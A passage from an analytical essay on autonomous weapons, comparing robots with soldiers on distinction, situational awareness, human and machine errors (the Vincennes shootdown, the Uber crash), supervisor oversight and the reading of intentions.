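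Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, reach a similar conclusion from a different rule. Soldiers may not attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of combat, which covers people who have surrendered, are too badly hurt to defend themselves, or are "in the power" of their enemy. Umbrello and Wood imagine a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets Iraqi foot soldiers in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but nothing that could damage a tank, and no radio to call for help. They haven't surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood argue that they are already out of combat. The tank crews may drive past, disarm or capture them, but may not simply open fire. If coalition infantry were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be legitimate targets because they could kill some of the infantry.

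A heavily armoured robot would often be in the same position as the tanks, and whether it may shoot could depend on whether one vulnerable human is beside it. This would apply to few of today's machines, since a rifleman can bring down a small drone, and destroying the enemy's equipment is an ordinary way to take part in a war. Armies would probably also resist this reading of the law, because they often attack people who can't hit back. Umbrello and Wood discuss one such case, a train carrying tanks and their crews that is still far from the front. They admit they have no direct reply, but point out that the law is already inconsistent here, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

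### When the robot can do less

A robot may also have fewer options than a soldier. In the hostage puzzle, a soldier could shout through the door, offer the gunmen a car, or pretend that forty more soldiers were outside. He could also order the man in the room of five to drop his gun, and learn a lot from whether the man obeyed. A robot that can only fire or hold its fire has none of these options, so it may face a real dilemma in a situation where a soldier would not.

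Better equipment could supply some of what is missing. With a loudspeaker and current language software, a robot could talk to the gunmen. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that machines can reliably recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that some autonomous weapons already have this ability. But someone also has to accept the surrender. The tank crews in the desert could tell the Iraqis to throw down their rifles and then drive over the weapons, but a drone built to explode on impact can do little except fly away. Negotiating is also difficult, because a gunman has to believe that the people who sent the robot will keep its promise of safe passage.

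It is harder to give a robot the ability to improvise. A commenter on Bogosian's post argued that automated systems tend to work well until one of their built-in assumptions fails, whereas people have common sense and can think in unfamiliar situations. Bogosian replied that soldiers also make mistakes when a battle doesn't match their training, and that armies are unlikely to want robots that make serious errors much more often than people do. That may be true of the overall error rate, but a robot could do better than soldiers on ninety-nine patrols and then, on the hundredth, fire on wedding guests who are shooting into the air. People who write moral puzzles look for unusual situations like this, so a robot's weakness at improvising would matter more in their puzzles than in its overall record.

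### Which soldier to compare it with

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law has never required perfection, in reply to critics who sometimes argue as if a weapon that might mistake a civilian for a fighter must be unlawful. Under the Rendulic Rule, courts judge people who plan or carry out attacks by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule is named after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted of needlessly laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him.

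The same rule can require different things of different people. An infantryman clearing a trench who hears an enemy soldier screaming and sees that he can no longer fight must spare him. A helicopter crew supporting the same attack can't hear the screams, and may lawfully fire on the same man. By this reasoning, an army that sends a small robot into the trench should probably have to meet the infantryman's standard, while one that launches a missile from ten miles away would not.

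But the rule applies to people, and no court will try a robot. The court would have to ask what the officer who launched it could reasonably have known, perhaps an hour before the shot. Wood thinks it is a mistake to treat robots as soldiers at all. He regards them as weapons, basically no different from land mines, and the law has separate rules for weapons. The treaties he cites forbid ammunition that makes death inevitable when disabling someone would be enough, though they don't require a rifleman to aim at people's legs.

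The comparison also depends on how good the soldier is assumed to be. Anderson's post began with an ethically ideal soldier, while Arkin compares robots with actual soldiers. He doesn't expect robots to be perfect on the battlefield, but he is convinced that they can do better than people. He relies heavily on a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

| Answers as Arkin reports them | Soldiers | Marines |
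|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent admitted mistreating non-combatants by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels. This supports Arkin's argument, since a robot need not have anything like anger.

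Sara Wood's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007) gives the army's response. Major General Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and she credited good leadership. This was too generous, since one in ten had reported acting on them. But she was right that ugly attitudes were much more common than the acts troops admitted to.

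Most of these figures have little to do with dilemmas. A soldier who kicks a shopkeeper isn't struggling with a hard choice. If robots never did such things, that would be an excellent reason to use them, but it wouldn't show that they could handle the hostage puzzle. The most relevant figures, in the last row of the table, are awkward for both Bogosian and critics. If the rules of engagement were an algorithm that told soldiers what to do, nearly a third of them shouldn't have been unsure how to act. But the figures also suggest that a human in the robot's position often wouldn't know the answer either. Arkin also compared real people with a machine that didn't exist. He listed several daunting problems that remained, including how to turn the laws of war into something a machine could use, and thought it too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

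Soldiers can also improve. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) studied an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Its leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their troops, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who admitted to needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share who had faced ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to fell from 30.0 to 11.2 percent. Fewer also reported hitting or kicking non-combatants, but that drop could have been due to chance.

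The study wasn't a randomised experiment. Officers had told the soldiers three or four months earlier what they ought to do, so the soldiers may have been less willing to admit doing otherwise, even anonymously. Still, if an hour or so of discussion accounts for even half of the change, the soldiers of 2006 are an easy standard for a robot to meet, and an army choosing between people and robots could also train its people better.

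The same study contains some evidence for Arkin's side. Exposure to intense combat was the strongest predictor of mistreating non-combatants, and post-traumatic stress disorder didn't predict it once the researchers took combat into account. If the relationship is causal, robots that took over the most dangerous jobs might prevent more abuse than we'd expect from the average figures.

Human failings sometimes protect people, too. To show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, Arkin cites a wartime study by S. L. A. Marshall in which only 15 percent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's numbers. But if many soldiers are reluctant to shoot, some civilians are alive because of it, and a robot would have that reluctance only if someone designed it in.

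### Tossing a coin

Bogosian returned to the subject in 2019, arguing that when people intractably disagree about the right thing to do, a coin flip would be just as good as relying on the judgment of a person picked at random. Critics therefore can't object to robots on the grounds that nobody has found the correct moral theory, because people don't have one either. He also considered such cases rare, and less important than the other effects of autonomous weapons. Some philosophers dispute the argument's assumption that only what happens matters, not the deliberation behind it.

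Bogosian is correct in a narrow sense, as the hostage puzzle shows. In the earlier case, p, the chance that the man in the room of five is a gunman, is 0.6. An officer who thinks killing is no worse than letting die (w = 1) would shoot him, and one who thinks it is five times as bad (w = 5) would not. If a large group of officers is split evenly between the two views, an officer picked at random is as likely to shoot as not, just as if a coin toss decided.

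But one option can still be better than the other despite this disagreement. If w is really 1, shooting the man has a loss of 2.4 and leaving him alone has a loss of 3. If w is really 5, the losses are 4 and 3. Someone who has no idea which half of the officers is right could average the two, which gives 3.2 for shooting and 3 for leaving him alone. Leaving him alone is better, because wrongly sparing him adds only 0.6 to the loss, while wrongly shooting him adds 1. Tossing a coin would give an average loss of 3.1. Philosophers disagree about whether one can average across moral views in this way, but Bogosian suggested that programmers could use political compromises that allow for moral uncertainty. Where such a compromise is available, it is better than tossing a coin.

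The coin does even worse when most officers agree. If 80 percent of them would hold their fire, a randomly chosen officer holds fire four times in five, and a coin only half the time. If the majority is usually right, the officer makes the right choice more often than the coin, and a robot that always follows the majority does so more often than either. People who disagree about some options also tend to agree about many others. All of these officers would reject firing neither round, which would lead to 8 expected deaths, so someone has to remove the terrible options before anyone tosses the coin.

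A larger problem is that a manufacturer settles on one rule and copies it into every machine, instead of tossing a coin for each case. Suppose the same contested choice arises once at each of a thousand checkpoints, and one of the two answers is in fact wrong. If a guard at each checkpoint tosses a coin, almost certainly between 450 and 550 of them will choose the wrong answer. If the manufacturer tosses one coin and installs the result in a thousand guns, there will be either no mistakes or a thousand. The average is 500 in both cases, but an army might survive 500 scattered mistakes and lose all public support after a thousand identical ones. An enemy can also learn a fixed rule, so if every gun holds its fire when there is a child in the front seat, bombers will start bringing children.

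The commenter who praised common sense had a similar worry about many machines failing together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped drive the American stock market down by around 10 percent within minutes, before it recovered. The commenter feared that American and Chinese weapons could start a war in a similar way. Bogosian replied that this would require automating the highest levels of command as well as the weapons, and that armies adopt automation slowly. He noted that tank crews shrank only from six to four in the seventy years after the Second World War. Target lock has since spread rapidly in Ukraine, which makes his point about slowness less reassuring than it was in 2017.

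A better reply is that soldiers don't act independently either. A thousand guards with the same rules of engagement will make many of the same mistakes. If the rules allow them to fire on any car that passes a certain marker, many families may die there. Copying a rule into machines makes this problem worse, but it also makes a mistake easier to correct, because one update can change every gun, while a thousand guards need retraining and some will forget it. Programmers could also have each gun independently make some decisions at random, which would prevent them from all failing at once. But two drivers who did the same thing at two checkpoints might then be treated differently for no reason. That already happens with human guards, but it would be harder to defend if an engineer had arranged it on purpose.

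## Situational awareness and who has more of it

The parity argument assumes that the robot and the soldier have the same information. In the hostage puzzle, this means they have the same p for the man in the room of five. But a robot and a soldier at the same door would notice different things and interpret them differently, so their estimates would often differ. Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to expect the machine's estimate to be better, and critics expect the opposite.

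Both sides are talking about situational awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. *Perception* is noticing what is there, *comprehension* is working out what it means for the task at hand, and *projection* is foreseeing what will happen next. Her model is probably the one that researchers use most, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023). Awareness in this sense doesn't require knowing everything. The colour of the walls in the room of five is irrelevant, but whether the man's pistol has a magazine in it matters a great deal.

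An agent can make errors at any level of situational awareness. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* lists the typical ones, using Endsley's classification, and they apply to the hostage puzzle as well as to an operating theatre.

| Level | Question about the room of five | Ways to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many people are there, and what is the standing man holding? | The information is missing, hard to make out, unwatched, misread or forgotten |
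| Comprehension | Is he guarding the others, or is he a captive too? | The agent has no suitable mental model, uses the wrong one, or relies too much on what is usual |
| Projection | What will he do when he hears a shot next door? | The agent has no suitable mental model, or assumes that a current trend will continue |

The puzzle's p covers only the first two levels. The third was settled by assumption, because every gunman whom the agent didn't stop was certain to kill all his hostages. Suppose instead that each gunman would carry out the threat with probability q. If w = 1, firing into the rooms of five and three now costs 2q + (1 − p) expected deaths, and leaving the man in the room of five alone costs 5pq. The two are equal when

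p = (1 + 2q)/(1 + 5q).

At q = 1 the threshold is 0.5, as before. At q = 0.5 it rises to about 0.57, because shooting a harmless man is certain to kill him, while a gunman the agent spares may not kill anyone. An agent that overestimates q will therefore shoot too readily even if its p is correct.

### Being unsure and being wrong

An agent with a low p can still have good situational awareness. If the evidence supports a p of 0.05, the agent knows almost everything it needs to, which is that the man is very probably a hostage. A p near 0.5 does reflect poor evidence, but an agent that gives this figure at least recognises how little it knows. A p that doesn't match the evidence is worse. If an agent's estimates are what statisticians call well calibrated, about 80 percent of the men to whom it assigns a p of 0.8 turn out to be gunmen.

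Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.4, but the agent believes it is 0.9. With w = 1, the agent shoots the man, which leads to 2.6 expected deaths instead of the 2.0 expected from leaving him alone. With w = 5, the same mistake leads to a loss of 5 instead of 2.

The agent also sees little reason to check. At p = 0.9, learning the truth seems to prevent only 0.3 expected deaths when w = 1, so the agent will pause to look only if the risk that the gunmen start killing in the meantime is below about 4 percent. An agent that correctly put p at 0.4 would accept a risk of up to 19 percent in order to look.

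### How researchers measure awareness

Asking people how aware they were is the simplest way to measure their awareness, but it works badly because someone who overlooked a second gunman doesn't know he overlooked him. Green and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which scores on a popular self-rating questionnaire didn't predict how well people answered factual questions about their situation. Judging awareness by results isn't reliable either, because a soldier who misunderstands the scene may still guess right.

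Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness directly. An operator carries out a mission in a simulator. At a random moment the testers freeze the simulation, hide the displays and ask questions like those in the table above. They compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation, and a higher share of correct answers means better awareness. The questions have to suit the job, so researchers first interview experts about the decisions operators make and the information they need. In another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running. The testers alert the operator that a question is waiting, let him accept it when he is less busy, and measure how long he takes to answer correctly. The two methods predict performance about equally well.

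Testers could run a machine through the same simulation, and its perception would be easier to test than a person's because they could read its stored data without interrupting it. A fair comparison would also record the confidence given with each answer. A soldier who gets 70 percent of the answers right and knows which ones are doubtful might be safer with a gun than a machine that gets 85 percent right and reports near certainty about all of them.

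But testers can't freeze a real battle, and they need to know the truth about a scene to mark the answers. SAGAT scores therefore come from situations that a designer thought of in advance. This is a bigger problem for testing machines, since critics worry most about how machines will handle unforeseen situations.

### What soldiers get wrong

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller accuses critics of comparing robots with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Heller reviews decades of psychological research to show that no such soldier exists.

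Some of the limits are physical. Performance on one task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25 percent for each day without sleep. Experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in a harsh combat simulation did worse on mental tests than drunk people. In another study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. When police officers had to tell armed suspects from surrendering ones, anxiety almost doubled their share of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 percent.

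Other errors come from the way people interpret what they see. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to mistake a harmless object in someone else's hand for a gun. When operators of the Patriot air defence system received conflicting signs about an aircraft, misleading information distorted their judgement more if it arrived early. People also tend to ignore how common something is. Heller borrows an example in which a commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof, finds one and destroys it, although most cars in the area look like that. The commander feels almost certain because the description fits, but if forty such Jeeps are on the road and nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that any one of them is carrying the officials is 0.025.

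This error has led American forces to kill civilians in Afghanistan. In 2015, they attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed dozens of civilians. They mistook it for a Taliban base, partly because it had the same kind of arches as a base nearby, though arches are common in that region. In 2021, a drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model at the same location, and the general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

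Some mistaken shots have causes other than bad eyesight or bad inference. In experiments that Heller describes, Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people brief images of black and white men holding guns or harmless objects. Participants wrongly shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men, yet they could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race. They needed less certainty before shooting a black man. In the terms of the hostage puzzle, they may have started with a higher p for black men or set a lower threshold for shooting them. Better awareness would correct the higher p but not the lower threshold.

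Heller argues convincingly that real soldiers fall short of the ideal, but less convincingly that it is only a matter of time before machines obey the law of war better than people do. The studies he relies on measure human error, many of them with tasks designed to provoke it, and don't test machines on the same tasks. He also accepts that a person would be better than a machine at recognising that children with realistic toy guns are playing.

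Heller doubts that training can remove these biases, and cites pessimistic reviews by the American and Canadian militaries. Asking people to take more care has little effect, and the more promising techniques need time that soldiers rarely have. The ethics discussions in Iraq were still successful, and soldiers reported less misconduct afterwards, but it is probably easier to persuade a soldier not to damage civilian property than to change what he perceives when he is short of sleep.

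### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai on a route that led toward the ship. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

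According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the cruiser's Aegis combat system collected accurate data, and its tapes showed the plane climbing steadily. But once, early in the flight, an operator using a separate device picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The device did not follow the plane automatically, and the operator had left it pointed at the airfield area, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial plane, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification. The plane didn't answer the ship's repeated radio warnings.

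When the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor responsible for reporting on aircraft announced that it was descending. He kept repeating this and was shouting by the end. His own console would have shown the plane climbing. The captain's large screens couldn't display a live altitude. His chief adviser on air threats could have read the correct altitude from his own console, but he passed on the report without looking. The adviser later explained that he had reacted to people he trusted, and that the data meant nothing to him.

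Captain Will Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats, and one of his ship's two guns had jammed. He ordered the attack about seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane and had less than a minute to make the final decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the ship fired two missiles at the airliner from nine miles away. All 290 people on board died.

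Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor's mistake was "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects facts that don't fit it. The mistaken story persisted after the attack. In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that investigators found the plane had been climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour.

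A single misreading can do a lot of damage, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the crew thought the plane was equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner that had just taken off. Suppose also that an attacker would be descending at that point 80 percent of the time and an airliner 5 percent of the time, and that both would otherwise be climbing. A correct report that the plane was climbing would have lowered the chance of an attack to about 17 percent, but the mistaken report that it was descending would have raised it to about 94 percent.

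Senior officers disagreed about whether the misreading mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles, and this one remained silent and was heading for the ship.

An automated system that read the altitude directly might have saved 290 people if Crist was right, but it might have fired anyway if Crowe was right. Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the system would still have had an unidentified plane coming straight at the ship, along with the misleading code. Whether it fired would have depended on how much weight its designers gave to one code that never appeared again. The case is good evidence that people can misread accurate sensors under stress, but it doesn't show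 that accurate sensors are enough to prevent such a mistake.

### What machines get wrong

The clearest advantage of machines is perception. They can watch a road all night without getting tired, and they can combine infrared images with radar and other data that no person could take in at once. Suppose fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of an apartment building, as in a case from Afghanistan that *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* describes. The soldiers don't know whether families are inside. If a network of drones has counted everyone going in and out since dawn, its data might show whether they are.

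The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2022) describes an analysis by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. The analysis found several places where software could help. Software could alert troops that people have wandered into the target area, or that a scene has changed since someone estimated the likely civilian deaths. It could warn troops that they may no longer be following the vehicle they started with. It could also identify the protected symbols on a hospital, which soldiers can miss because many battlefield sensors use infrared. These are sensible responses to known mistakes, but showing that software does help is harder than identifying where it could.

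Heller cites a machine vision system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a security product that recognised certain weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty. These figures need careful reading because both are several years old and neither comes from a battlefield, where smoke may obscure an object or its owner may be hiding it.

Even a correct accuracy figure of 95 percent can mislead. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time, both about people with rifles and about people without them. In a town where 20 people in every 1,000 carry a rifle, it flags 19 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 who are unarmed, so a flagged person has only a 28 percent chance of being armed. In a trench where nine people in ten have rifles, the chance is over 99 percent. If the software reports "95 percent" in both places, it makes the same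 mistake as the commander with the white Jeep. If someone knows how common rifles are in each place, the designers can correct this by including that figure in the calculation.

Machine perception has improved faster than some critics expected. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) argued that sensors could tell that something was a human but not much else, and predicted only limited progress in narrow settings over the next 50 years. Software can now describe what people in a photograph are wearing, holding and doing. But the paper's example of the Harpy drone, which homes in on enemy radars, still applies. The drone may perceive a radar signal perfectly but have no comprehension of the target, because it can't tell from the signal whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school.

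A machine can also learn a misleading pattern from its training data. Devitt describes software that was supposed to predict which Covid patients would become seriously ill. The sickest patients in its training data had been lying down when doctors scanned them, so the software learned to treat lying down as a sign of serious illness. A weapon could make the same kind of mistake if, say, most of the fighters in its training images stood beside pickup trucks. It might do well in tests that used similar images but then attack farmers standing beside their trucks.

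An experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a highway in Arizona. The accident shows how a machine's failure at one level can spread to the next. The car's sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification and treated her as a series of separate vehicles, which made it hard to predict her path. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then changed this to "other" with 1.5 seconds left. It planned to steer around her but couldn't. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who held to one wrong interpretation, the software never kept an interpretation long enough to act on it.

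The enemy will try to cause such errors. Heller points out that fighters have fooled human soldiers for centuries by pretending to surrender or dressing as civilians, so machines are not uniquely vulnerable to deception. But machines and soldiers can fall for different tricks, and a trick that fools one machine will probably fool every copy of it. A pattern painted on a lorry might confuse software but only look odd to a soldier, while a tearful story at a checkpoint might fool only the soldier.

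Jamming also affects robots and soldiers differently. If the enemy cuts its radio link, a robot with its own cameras can still see, but it stops receiving data from other sensors, including perhaps the news that refugees have started using the road. A soldier who loses his radio misses the same message, but he can question the refugees he meets.

### The person who has to approve the strike

Many people would deal with these weaknesses by requiring a human supervisor to approve each attack. At best, the supervisor has the machine's sensor data and also notices what the machine misses. At worst, the supervisor knows less than either the machine or a soldier at the scene, because all the information comes through a narrow video link and the machine has already filtered it.

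A human supervisor often has too little time to understand a situation. Someone supervising twenty drones, with a permission request from each every ten minutes, has an average of 30 seconds per request. That is enough to check that the picture shows a man with a long object, but hardly enough to find out who he is or why he is there. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* argues that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time and awareness to use it. Commanders who decide before a mission have time to think but know less about what the machine will encounter, while a supervisor who decides during the mission has the latest information but may have only seconds.

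Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adds that slow operations are hard to supervise as well as fast ones. Nobody can follow a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or pay close attention for weeks to an underwater drone that does almost nothing. She proposes that commanders work through an autonomous system's behaviour in simulation before they authorise it, with fast actions slowed down and slow ones sped up, and then record in an "advance control directive" what it may do. This would help them understand the machine, but they still wouldn't know who will be present when it operates.

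People also pay less attention when a machine does most of the work. British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer their watches went on, and psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War. In an experiment that Green and colleagues describe, operators who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those who did some or all of the work themselves.

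The Uber car had a human supervisor, who was on her phone. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one the year before, and had made the safety system less sensitive because its alerts distracted drivers. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The alarm came too late for even an attentive person to do anything, but the supervisor could have seen Herzberg earlier if she had been watching the road.

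A decision aid can also make supervisors too confident. Suppose the software estimates p at 0.8 but displays only the word "hostile". A supervisor who trusts the label completely will act as if p were 1, even if the threshold for this attack is 0.9. Displaying the number would help if the software is well calibrated. Devitt worries that aids built on large language models will be especially persuasive, because people more readily accept information that is easy to take in, regardless of the system's limits.

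### Awareness as a condition of responsibility

Devitt holds that a person, including a supervisor, is morally responsible for a decision only if they were free to make it, could act on it, and had situational awareness. Someone who was badly informed isn't to blame, unless that was their own doing. An army that wants a responsible human in charge should therefore check that its operators meet these conditions before it deploys the system in war.

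Devitt suggests assessing awareness with existing methods such as SAGAT, SPAM and self-ratings. The questions would have to cover the machine as well as the scene, since a supervisor needs to know what the software is doing and where it tends to fail. To assess freedom and ability, she adds questions to the critical decision method, an established technique for studying how people make decisions. Researchers would ask operators when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement, or capable of making the decision, and what changed when they stopped feeling that way.

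The awareness test is the most useful part of this proposal. Suppose testers freeze a simulation just after a supervisor has approved a strike, and she can't say how many people were in the targeted building or why the software chose it. If most supervisors fail, the army can't honestly claim that a human is judging each attack. It could then give them fewer drones to supervise or more time, and test them again.

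The questions about feelings are weaker evidence, as are self-ratings of awareness, because a supervisor's impressions can be wrong. She may feel fully in control just because the software's explanations are clear, or feel responsible for a death she could not have prevented. Someone would also have to choose a pass mark. A supervisor who answers 80 percent of the questions correctly might be aware enough to approve an attack on a lone radar but not one on a house. The choice is partly moral because it depends on how bad the mistakes would be, just as the threshold for p depends on w.

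### When the robot knows less

A robot has less difficulty than a soldier in knowing the decisive fact when an instrument can measure it and the soldier is tired, frightened or overloaded. Examples include the altitude of Flight 655, the number of people who have entered a building since dawn, and the source of a radar signal. In these cases, the robot can justifiably have a p closer to 0 or 1. Its advantage is greatest when it can also accept the risk of moving closer.

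The dilemma is about equally hard for a robot and a soldier when neither can get the missing fact. If the pistol in the room of five looks the same loaded or empty, and the man stands still and says nothing, neither a soldier's experience nor a better camera will reveal whether it is loaded. Both should then arrive at roughly the same p and admit that it is uncertain, and if that p is 0.5, the robot's estimate is no worse than the soldier's.

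A robot has less situational awareness than a soldier when the meaning of a scene depends on something outside its data. A soldier who has patrolled a street for months may know that the man on the roof with a long tube repairs chimneys. A drone that arrived five minutes ago won't have this information unless someone has supplied it. A robot may also be at a disadvantage because its owners bought a cheap camera, but that problem is specific to that robot. In either case, the greatest danger is that its software will assign a probability of 0.95 to a conclusion when the evidence supports only 0.3.

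Designers can reduce this danger by making a weapon hold its fire whenever a scene looks unlike those in its training data. That protects the man on the roof, but an army can then expect its enemies to disable the weapon by showing it something unfamiliar, which is easy to do. Devitt mentions protesters in San Francisco who immobilised driverless cars this way, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

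## Whether telling a fighter from a civilian is a moral judgement

The discussion of better cameras so far assumes that an agent first finds out who is a fighter and then decides, as a separate step, whether to shoot. In 2010, commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether those steps are separate. One had read Ronald Arkin's book on governing lethal robots and thought the job was mostly to build the rules of war into the machine, which would leave very little to judgement. Another asked how the robot would tell an enemy soldier from a noncombatant, or notice that a man was surrendering or badly wounded. This commenter said the rules might be nearly algorithmic, but applying them was not. The reply was that recognising a noncombatant isn't an ethical problem, and that the truly ethical cases were ones like a man who surrenders and then seems to turn aggressive.

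Arkin designed his software along the same lines. The journalist Mark Anderson (2010) reports in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* that an early version of Arkin's ethical governor, the component that blocks unlawful attacks, assumed that the robot could already tell legitimate targets from everyone else. Dividing the work this way could be harmless, just as a doctor can study how to treat a disease before anyone has a good test for it, but it is a mistake if recognising a target already involves moral choices.

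### Reading intentions

In a war where all enemy fighters wear uniforms, soldiers can recognise them mostly by sight. In *Killing Made Easy*, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that in such a war these weapons might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombardment. He worries instead about insurgencies, where fighters dress like civilians. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello wrote about the same problem. According to the summary in *Robot Ethics*, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, soldiers in these wars have to make snap judgements about people by ascribing mental states to them based on their behaviour.

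Guarini and Bello's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Where civilians may be present, a soldier has to work out who is a combatant.
2. This often requires working out what people intend.
3. To work out what people intend, it often helps to know what they feel.
4. A machine without emotions can't predict other people's feelings from its own.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used this argument to conclude that robots could not tell a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter. In its example, two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother chases them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier can identify with her fear and see that nobody means harm, whereas a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running toward it.

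The fourth premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if the machine has no other way to predict what people feel. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *The Case against Killer Robots (link)*, a commenter compared this to arithmetic. People do sums on their fingers or memorise multiplication tables, and a computer needs neither. Bello doesn't seem to have thought the obstacle was permanent either. His slides for a talk, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, describe a research programme at the US Office of Naval Research that aimed to build machines able to recognise intentions and reason about the mental states of adversaries. He listed moral emotions among the things researchers needed to study and formalise. But he thought the systems that encoded the rules of engagement and the law of war at the time had nothing like common sense.

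People also read intentions without any fellow feeling. Mark Anderson describes how Colonel David Sullivan was supervising a drone crew in Nevada in 2007 when the crew found four men on an Afghan hilltop at two in the morning, well placed to ambush an American raiding party. Nobody had reported friendly troops there, and Sullivan ordered the ten-minute launch sequence to begin. Then he noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and had never seen them exercise. Commanders checked with their field units again, one of the men on the screen picked up a phone, and Sullivan stopped the strike on what turned out to be American soldiers.

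Sullivan wondered how anyone could build such a gut instinct into software, but his inference didn't depend on knowing how the men felt. Suppose he had thought there was a 90 percent chance that they were Taliban, and that American soldiers in such a place would be exercising 20 percent of the time but Taliban only 1 percent. The push-ups should then have lowered his estimate to about 31 percent. A machine could do that calculation if it had the figures. Recognising that push-ups matter is harder, because nobody would have thought to put them on a list.

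Frightened soldiers misread intentions too. In the LessWrong discussion, someone doubted that a real soldier would pause to sympathise with the mother, because armies train soldiers to react fast and take no chances with their comrades' lives. Someone else recalled American soldiers who had fired on a camera crew and mocked them as incompetent terrorists. A more practical reply was that nobody should send an autonomous weapon into a street full of families. That may be good advice, but anyone who gives it accepts Human Rights Watch's point about such streets.

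Even if all four premises are true and no machine can overcome the problems they describe, they don't make recognition a moral judgement. The mother's intention is a hidden fact, and working it out takes what Endsley called comprehension and projection, so it is part of the difficulty of knowing the facts. If Guarini and Bello's argument works, it shows that a robot needs an understanding of psychology as well as cameras.

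### A word without a definition

Sharkey has a different argument. A computer can follow the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" only if it has a precise definition of a civilian, and the law of war doesn't contain one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who don't belong to any of several categories of combatant.

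This argument applies to programs made of written rules, but engineers can also train a model on thousands of labelled examples without defining the category. Soldiers learn in much the same way, and a sergeant who couldn't give a precise legal definition of "civilian" can still recognise most of the civilians he meets.

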